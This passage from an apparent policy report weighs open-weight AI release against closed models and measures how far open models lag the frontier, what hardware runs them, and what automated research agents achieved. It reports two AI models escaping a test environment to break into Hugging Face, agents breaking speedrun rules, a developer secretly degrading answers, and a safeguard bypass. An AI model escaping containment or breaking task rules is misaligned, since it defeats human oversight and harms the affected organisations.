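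The historical record is weaker evidence about a completely different kind of algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects. The record may also reflect where people have looked for improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests that an AI trying to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

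Even then, the individual would have to stay ahead of the large laboratories, which Alexander expects to adopt any new method quickly. The individual would keep up only if extra compute added little, or if the method led to something decisive before any laboratory could copy it. Byrnes predicts the second outcome, and the data on past language models can't rule it out.

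## The view that open release is worth its risks

Defenders of open release generally accept that it has risks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that relying only on closed models is dangerous too. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories. Some, such as Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips or computing time that open models run on.

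Applied to AI research, the view is that many people should be able to run their own AI researcher, even though some will misuse it. Four arguments support this view, some much stronger than others.

### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not publish. Much of their research needs the weights, because it involves examining a model's internal workings or retraining it to see what changes. Closed developers do not offer equivalent access. If all this is true, having only closed models would leave developers largely to judge their own work.

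Good evidence supports the claim that research needs weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers that needed the weights of an open model and 137 that used closed models. Of the eight ways they found of using a model, five, including compressing a model and combining it with another, were possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly required them. Prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, did not require the weights, and it was almost the only way researchers used closed models.

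The sample shows what research weights make possible, but not what share of all research depends on them. Most of the open models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence for releasing mid-sized models than for releasing the most capable ones. Some research also requires more than weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers also need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source.

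One objection is that scrutiny does not require a public download. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers let only credentialed researchers download the riskiest models, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other researchers could experiment on a model in a sandbox without holding its weights. Miller and colleagues agree that closed developers could in theory offer far more access, but note that these developers have a reason not to, because they want to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

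Supporters of open release reply that a developer who grants access can also shape it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of how its hidden limits worked. If a user asked for help with tasks such as building systems for large training runs, Anthropic would weaken the answer by altering the prompt or the model itself. Someone measuring how well Claude does AI research could therefore have measured these weakened answers instead of the model's full ability. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic backed down, it made the limits visible but did not remove them.

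This is a good reason to give researchers access that the developer cannot quietly alter. A public institute that held the weights and vetted its users could also provide such access, so the argument does not require publishing the most dangerous models.

### Models that nobody else can switch off

Anyone who depends on a company's service can lose it when they need it most. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight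 Chinese model, on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the attack data and the credentials in it private.

A government can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic had dealt with a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards (AI Safety Newsletter, *AISN #76*). Anyone running an automated researcher on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. The episode revived a debate in Europe about technological dependence, according to Nachez's *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5*.

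Without open models, poorer countries would often have no model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips AI needs. The United States and China together host 49 such centres, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without them cannot train a competitive model, but it can download an open one and adapt it to its own language and institutions. Gomes argues that cheaper access to closed services would not solve the problem, because the country would still depend on a foreign provider and send it national data.

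However, attackers can download the same model and remove its safeguards. Microsoft and the other signatories expect wide access to strengthen defence, but Anthropic, in its reply to the letter, considers the opposite at least as likely. Its main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even a fast vaccine programme takes years. Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, because the model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, so whether open release favours them depends on the kind of attack.

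Closed developers could instead vet defenders in advance and give them a less restricted model. Anthropic does this with Mythos, but the June order also cut off Mythos 5, so even the organisations it trusted lost access. Running a model on the defender's own machine avoids that problem, but attackers can get the same model.

### Fewer people inside the laboratories

The third argument starts from the many skilled people needed to build a frontier model. They can object to a decision, resign or talk to a journalist, and their cooperation is hard to replace. Automated research would let a company do without most of them. A company might do this without any bad motive, because automated researchers may be cheaper and faster. A few executives could then direct the work while hardly anyone else knew what it involved.

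If a chief executive tried to make the company's models secretly favour the executive's own interests, many employees would currently have a chance to notice. Perhaps nobody would if AI agents wrote the code, ran the training and prepared the safety reports. A small group is also easier to bribe, threaten or replace, so the danger does not depend on who is in charge today. As businesses and governments rely more on AI, control of one of these companies would bring more influence over everyone else.

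Staff sometimes act as a check. In July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some signatories were executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. However, a fully automated laboratory would have far fewer people who could write such a letter.

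Limits on outside research could make the imbalance worse. In a complaint about Fable 5 quoted by Goldman, Jeremy Howard said that Anthropic used its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier.

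The argument's weak point is its proposed remedy, because publishing one company's weights does not return human researchers to another company's laboratory or reveal what that company's agents are doing. It may also do little to increase competition among the leading developers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA judged that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for advanced models, because compute and other resources remain scarce, though it thought competition among products built on the models might increase.

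Defenders of openness can reply that open models at least give customers an alternative and sustain a community of outsiders who understand the technology. Konwinski goes further and wants a research commons with enough resources to compete, though not "openness at all costs". Such a commons would be a better counterweight than open models alone, mainly because it would include compute. More direct remedies would be to keep people involved in important decisions, protect whistleblowers and give independent auditors access. AI agents could help with the auditing if people outside the company's leadership controlled the agents.

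### Where restricted users go

Gomes argues that restricting models shifts risk more than it reduces it. People who are refused a model still want one, files are easy to copy, and developers in other countries will keep publishing theirs. Users therefore turn to suppliers with less oversight or to tools that nobody monitors.

Gomes's evidence includes a network, broken up by US authorities, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These figures show that people evade rules, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. Some would-be users would presumably give up, and a restriction that stopped half of them could still reduce the risk.

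The argument is also weaker for downloaded models than for services. Developers already can't see what a person does with a model run at home, so switching from a French model to a Chinese one doesn't make that person harder to monitor. The argument is stronger for a researcher whom a closed service turns away, because the provider loses the chance to monitor the work.

A mistaken release is also harder to correct than a mistaken restriction, because the US government could lift its restrictions on Fable 5, but no government can undo a release. Supporters of open release usually answer that holding back a model achieves little if a competitor is about to publish a similar one. That is sometimes true, though even a short delay has some value.

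Gomes wants safeguards built into the chips that run the models. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers, with more openness where they can demonstrate more safety. Neither concludes that developers should release everything.

### How much risk an open research agent adds

All four arguments are easier to accept if open release adds little danger. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis of marginal risk incomplete in six. Their test has six steps, which apply to automated AI research as follows.

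1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "AI research" is too broad, since most of it is harmless. More specific threats are a person who retrains a model to help with attacks, a small group that loses control of a research agent, and a well-funded organisation that uses open agents to catch up with the frontier.
2. Establish the risk that exists without the new model. Anyone can already read published methods, download older open models and pay for access to a closed model that is usually a better researcher.
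3. Examine existing defences. Closed providers can monitor and refuse requests. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 target large-scale development, so someone tuning a small training script is much less likely to encounter them. The shortage of compute is a defence as well, and it works whichever model a person uses.
4. Estimate what the open model adds. For tuning a script, it adds almost nothing. For building a system beyond the frontier, it adds little to an individual's chances, because the individual still lacks the compute. It adds most where a provider would refuse or notice, as with retraining a model for attacks or running an agent without precautions. It also helps organisations that have plenty of compute but no access to the best closed models.
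5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce that risk. Nobody can monitor research on a private machine, so defences have to work later, for example by fixing vulnerable software before an attack.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones here are that strong closed models stay widely available and that research on small machines does not produce very large advances.

By this estimate, ordinary research at home adds little risk. Deliberate misuse could add considerable risk, but the estimate for misuse is very uncertain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

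How much an open model adds also depends on what closed developers do. If they all stopped serving AI researchers, the same open model would add much more to both legitimate research and misuse.

Assessments of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, explicitly assuming that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later Anthropic initially held back its Mythos-class models because they were so good at finding such flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats a comparison made at release as not enough to settle the question of later harm.

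The test can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so ten models in a row could each add a small risk and pass, even if the total increase was large. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test also does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They leave out scenarios in which AI takes over, so their test was not designed for the loss of control that worries many critics of open models.

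### The disagreement with the diffusion view

Defenders of open release can accept most of what the diffusion view predicts. Howard hopes for the same spread of capability that Kembery describes as proliferation, but sees it as democratisation. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous ability is worse in the hands of many unaccountable people or of only a few companies and governments. They also differ in how much they value people's freedom to study and change the technology they depend on.

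The dispute is often about who has to provide evidence of a model's safety or harm. Microsoft and its co-signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that the risks are manageable before a developer openly releases an advanced model. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban, but wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Because open release can't be undone, the case for testing first is strong for models that might help cause mass casualties, but much weaker for a model that can only tune small training scripts.

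Two arguments for openness are also in tension. Research at home looks fairly safe largely because it is unlikely to produce anything more powerful than the large laboratories have, but outside research can counterbalance those laboratories only if it is powerful enough to matter to them. Universities and companies with substantial compute might be able to do so where individuals could not, but open weights would also help hostile governments with substantial compute.

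## How far behind open models are, and what it takes to run them

The first two steps of the diffusion argument are that open-weight models able to do AI research will follow soon after closed ones, and that individuals will be able to run them. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the first step, putting open models about three to seven months behind closed ones. The second step is harder to defend for the strongest open models, which now need far more memory than a personal computer has. The best models that run entirely on one gaming card are roughly a year behind.

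### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot. In mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had the same score as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap reopened only when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

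Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The earlier estimate of the lag was 3.5 months, and the increase is well within that estimate's uncertainty, so it is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

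The lag is longer for some individual skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, compares how well models find and exploit security flaws. The best open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

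The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In a later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

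The most recent general estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is shorter. It uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after the release of the first closed model to reach its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

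### Why the estimates differ

How far GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, lags behind closed models depends heavily on the test. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind on a general index. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

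K3.1 Pro's results are also uneven. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5, while a closed model scored 65.0. AI research requires sustained work on long projects as well as short tasks, so the longer lags are probably the better guide to when an open-weight model could do it.

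Test conditions also affect measured performance. Interconnects notes that standard evaluations run models in a simple loop with basic tools, whereas developers train them to work inside more elaborate software such as Claude Code. Agent Arena instead ranks models using users' reactions and command errors in actual agent sessions. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models there and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. This is consistent with K3.1 Pro being useful but clearly behind the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

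The treatment of statistical noise makes a large difference to the estimated lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is above GPT-5, which was eight months older and scored 150.0, but below GPT-5.2, which was four months older and scored 153.7. Whether K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5.2 depends on whether a two-point difference is more than noise. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. By this test, which requires only that the open model might be as good, the average lag is four months. It grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher, meaning that it is probably as good. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a gap of 8 points is worth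 about seven months.

The date of measurement matters because a lag grows until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the older closed model had changed. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes the age of the frontier model that today's open model matches from the time it will take an open model to match today's frontier, which nobody can measure until one does. A big advance can make that wait longer than past averages suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch AI's index. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an increase as large as the average gap measured in May.

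An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of four to seven months, because closed models had made unusually large advances in cyber skills that April. The lag indicates how long defenders have to prepare, but the difference in ability matters more when attackers and defenders use their models at the same time.

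Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not release all their best models. Luck biases the estimates in the other direction. The first model to pass a given score has often done slightly better than it would on a second attempt, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early.

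Leaving out private models matters most for automated research. With a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of OpenAI's research intern would arrive between December 2026 and April 2027. But this lag starts at a closed model's public release. If a laboratory has used the model privately for some months before then, outsiders are further behind in research than these figures suggest. The forecast also assumes that open models catch up in research skills as fast as in the skills that benchmarks measure.

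### Models that fit on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far models small enough to run on one top gaming card lag behind the frontier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and then cost under $2,500. The best models that fit on it matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers.

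The difference may arise because, as Epoch AI notes, developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The lag in ordinary use may therefore be longer than the scores suggest. Tuning a model to LM Arena is harder, although its voters may reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones. Twelve months is the safer figure for someone who needs a model to do unfamiliar work.

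Epoch AI's list of findings on open models has no newer estimate for gaming cards, but its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was at the frontier when it came out eleven months earlier, scored 144.6. A 35-billion-parameter model can fit on the card, so the lag still seems to have been about a year at most. This check relies on only one model, whose score is uncertain by several points.

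To decide which models would fit, Epoch AI assumed quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers often use 16 bits per parameter, but with care a model still works well at 4. The memory needed for the weights is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, needs 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version is too big for an RTX 5090, but the 4-bit version uses less than half of the card's memory.

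Much of the free space soon fills up, because a model also stores information about the text it has already read and written, in what engineers call the KV cache. Epoch AI allowed 2 GiB for other software and 6.6 GiB for the cache, enough for 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a typical model. A GiB is about 7% more than a GB. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer, which would raise the cache to about 15 GiB and lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B would then be slightly too large, unless its design or the user's software made the cache smaller. Research agents need room for long texts more than most users do, because they read code, logs and earlier results.

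### The strongest open model does not fit

*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the October version, lists the same total, rounded to 2.8 trillion. Moonshot improved the model by doing much more post-training on the same base, so the better version needs no more storage.

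K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Moonshot stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format and keeps some at higher precision, so the download is about 1.56 TB, or 49 times the memory of an RTX 5090. That size already includes most of the savings from quantising.

Featherless, a company that sells access to K3, lists a more compressed version that uses about 2 bits per parameter and takes up 861 GB. The company says this version is measurably worse at long chains of reasoning. The smallest version is the least faithful to the original and still takes up 466 GB, almost as much as the memory of 15 gaming cards. Featherless gains when people decide not to run K3 themselves, but the file sizes are easy to check.

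K3 uses few of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of the network are divided into 896 smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses 16 of them for each token. The model therefore does only about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters. But the router may choose a different 16 for the next token, so the machine still has to keep all 896 in storage it can read quickly.

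Open models have grown much faster than the size of model a gaming card can run. In July 2024 the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1-405B, was about 14 times as large as the 28-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI calculated for the top card of the time. Two years later K3 was 70 times as large as the limit for the RTX 5090. A short lag for the best open model is therefore a weaker guide than it used to be to what someone can run at home.

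A user on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 worked out which servers can hold the model. Eight Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 GB each, have 2.3 TB in total, enough for the weights and a reasonable cache. Eight of the older B200s are not enough, so a user would need sixteen. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, can hold only the 2-bit version. K3 can therefore run only at the very top of the modest-hardware range, on a rented server with eight of the newest chips.

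Ergo is easier to run. Raschka's catalogue lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At 4 bits its weights would need 550 GB, about half the memory of an eight-H200 server. The lag therefore depends on the machine. On Raschka's figures, it is about three months with eight B300s and six months with eight H200s, if Ergo works well at 4 bits. With one gaming card, it is closer to a year.

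### How fast the models run

A model that fits may still be too slow to be useful. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active weights from memory. For a single stream of text this sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. At 4 bits per parameter, a chip running K3 reads about 52 GB for each token, because 104 billion parameters are active. For a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, the chip reads 13.5 GB. The table applies the formula to four machines. The chips' bandwidths come from Nvidia's specifications, and the figure of 576 GB per second for a server's ordinary memory comes from Featherless.

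| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Kimi K3 | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB | Does not fit | 133 tokens per second |
| Server with ordinary memory | 2 TB | 0.58 TB | 11 tokens per second | 43 tokens per second |
| Eight H200s | 1.13 TB | 38 TB | Only the 2-bit version fits | 2,800 tokens per second |
| Eight B300s | 2.3 TB | 64 TB | 1,200 tokens per second | 4,700 tokens per second |

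Real speeds are lower, especially on several chips, which have to exchange results many times for each token. The post on Moonshot AI's page cites tests by the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, on chips of the B300's generation. K3 produced 118 tokens per second for each user, about a tenth of the limit for eight B300s. It reached 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens, so the formula's limit, which assumes one reading per token, does not apply.

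Mixture-of-experts designs also help on a gaming card, provided the whole model fits in its memory. The model behind Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the card reads about 1.5 GB per token, so the theoretical limit on an RTX 5090 is about 1,200 tokens per second, nine times the limit for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model's weights take up somewhat more memory, though.

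A person whose graphics card has too little memory for a model can try offloading, which means keeping some of the weights in the computer's main memory or on its drive, both of which are slower. The card can hold the parts that every token needs and perhaps the most often used experts. If all of K3's active weights came from a drive that reads 10 GB per second, each token would take about five seconds. At that speed, an agent would need about six days to write 100,000 tokens, and a research project can easily use that many in an afternoon.

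The server with ordinary memory is more practical. Featherless considers it suitable for overnight jobs but too slow for an agent. That judgment is slightly too strict, because an automated researcher can also work overnight, and some experiments take hours regardless of the model's speed. The low daily output is a bigger drawback. At 11 tokens per second, K3 could write at most 950,000 tokens a day, and in practice considerably fewer.

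### Owning, renting and buying tokens

An individual can run an open-weight model on a machine they own or rent, or they can pay a company that already runs it, usually by the token. Paying a company is by far the cheapest way for one person to use K3.

Owning the hardware makes sense mainly for small models. According to Featherless, a server with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000, and running K3 at close to full quality takes two such servers. Many hobbyists can afford a gaming card, but Epoch AI's price of under $2,500 dates from August 2025. Since then, AI data centres have bought so much memory that they caused a general shortage in 2026, which has made computers more expensive. The shortage is particularly bad for anyone who wants to run K3 from ordinary memory, because memory is most of what such a machine needs.

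By renting servers, an individual can afford to run much larger models for a short time. Featherless gives a median price of $4.29 an hour for one H200. Eight of them cost about $34 an hour, or roughly $2,500 for three days. Running K3 at full quality takes sixteen, which cost about $69 an hour, or $4,900 for three days. Renting sixteen all year would cost around $600,000, so renting suits a short project much better than year-round research.

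Buying tokens costs much less than running the model oneself. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives K3.1 Pro's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At that price, buying as many tokens as the server with ordinary memory could write in a full day would cost less than $10. The sixteen rented H200s would have to write about 1,900 tokens per second to match that price. The threshold is lower for an agent that reads much more than it writes, since a buyer also pays for the tokens read, but one agent would still leave most of the capacity unused.

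Providers can charge so little because they serve many customers at once. Each time the chips read a set of weights, they can use it for many people's requests, which spreads the cost. An individual could do the same by running dozens of agents in parallel, which would make renting a better deal as long as the project had enough separate work for them all.

Weaker models can cost much less still. Reading a million tokens and writing a million costs $12 with K3.1 Pro and $0.75 with small models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax, at off-peak prices. AISI compared the cost of simulated attacks that could each use up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, so its cost advantage could be smaller when measured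 per successful attack.

Someone who buys tokens is less independent than someone who downloads the model, because the company running it can monitor and refuse requests much as a closed developer can. But the company has less power over its customers than a closed developer does, since other companies can offer the same weights and a determined customer can rent a server. Changing the weights, for example to remove safeguards, usually requires owning or renting a machine. The people regulators worry about most therefore have a reason to pay more or settle for a smaller model.

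For ordinary research, an individual can combine these options by buying tokens for the agent and renting chips for its experiments, so that the two do not compete for the same hardware. The $2,500 that rents eight H200s for three days could instead buy about 250 million output tokens from K3.1 Pro, so it makes sense to spend a modest part of the budget on tokens and the rest on chips. A hobbyist with one gaming card can do the same on a smaller scale, running experiments on the card and paying a few dollars a day for an agent whose model is too large to fit on it.

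## What automated research on small machines has achieved

The third step of the diffusion argument is that models running on hardware an individual can afford will do useful research. Experiments from 2026 support this for narrow problems that a computer can score automatically. Agents have made small training programs more efficient, improved small open models and, in one case, edited a model's weights directly. In most of these experiments, though, the researcher was a closed model running on its developer's servers, and only the testing happened on a small machine. The best evidence that an open-weight model can do this research comes from Kimi K3, which roughly matched the second-best closed model in a large comparison in August. Agents have so far invented few new methods.

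### Overnight experiments on one chip

Karpathy published autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an agent change anything in one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. A person writes the agent's instructions in another file. Each training run lasts five minutes, so an agent can try about a hundred changes overnight. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and a lower score means better predictions.

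Karpathy left an agent working for about two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes worth keeping, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11%. The larger model was still tiny compared with commercial ones. Tuning a training script is the simplest kind of automated research, and a person had already chosen the script, the score and the instructions.

Karpathy tested the program on a single H100, which anyone can rent. But the AI model doing the research typically did not run on that machine. A short guide to the project, *autoresearch*, lists Claude and OpenAI's Codex as typical agents, and both normally use closed models. Someone who repeats the experiment this way therefore still depends on a closed developer.

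Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, turned Karpathy's program into a broader test. They gave agents nine goals, such as making the model smaller or reducing the memory it needs during training, while keeping its predictions almost as good. The agents were again closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each search could try up to 100 changes, and each change got at most ten minutes of training on one A100, an older data-centre chip. That adds up to at most about 17 hours of training, which would cost around $70 even at Featherless's price of $4.29 an hour for a newer H200.

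One search using Opus 5 cut the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million. Another reduced peak training memory from 44 GiB to less than 0.4 GiB, so a program that had needed a data-centre chip would fit on almost any graphics card. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a conventional tuning program that could adjust only a preset list of settings. It cut the model to 26 million parameters and did worst overall, so the agents were doing more than adjusting settings.

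The searches produced 32 distinct findings. In one, the agent used a single block of the network eight times in place of eight different blocks, with a weight for each pass learned in training. Chen and colleagues point out that this closely resembles recently published work, though the details differ. The agents' training data may have included similar papers, so it is hard to tell how much they discovered rather than recalled.

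Some findings also helped in longer training. An agent that could pick from the whole collection built a program that scored 0.9112 bits per byte after an hour of training, compared with 0.9295 for the original at the same model size. Programs taken unchanged from the ten-minute searches did less well. At the half-hour mark, one had needed 43% less training text than the original to reach the same score, but all six that Chen and colleagues retrained had fallen behind the original by the end of the hour. These programs lowered the learning rate on a schedule suited to ten-minute runs.

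### Two experiments on the nanoGPT speedrun

Much of the other evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters efficiently. Each entry must reach a fixed loss on text outside the training data. On the main track, entrants minimise training time on eight H100s. On the optimizer track, they minimise the number of training steps, and can change only the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights) and related settings such as the learning rate. An entry can win this track even if each of its steps takes longer, so fewer steps do not always mean faster training.

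Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in May on the speedrun's optimizer track. The company, which trains models and builds tools for research agents, let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work for two weeks on otherwise idle chips. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost roughly $60,000 to rent. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human mark of 2,990.

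People contributed a lot to this result. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. The agents could also read other people's entries, and Claude's record relied on an optimizer, Contra-Muon, that a human contributor had posted. Claude found it only because the staff had restarted the agent. In another session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

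Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a much larger study from August, removed most of this help. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200s. The agents started with a script that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. They could not use the internet except to reach their own model, and an automatic prompt told them to carry on when they got stuck. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from random starting points that it could not change. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce only about once in a thousand times.

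The best human entry claimed 2,600 steps, so there was a gap of 690 steps to close. An agent's score is the share of that gap it closed:

share closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) ÷ 690

The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column shows the estimated rent for the eight chips at $4.29 an hour each, or about $824 a day in total. It excludes the cost of the researcher model.

| Researcher model | Weights | Closed after 24 hours | Closed by the end | Days | Chip rental |
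|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 | $7,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 | $2,400 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 24% | 52.2% | 3.6 | $3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 16% | 39.4% | 3.0 | $2,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 | $5,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 13% | 20.3% | 1.8 | $1,500 |
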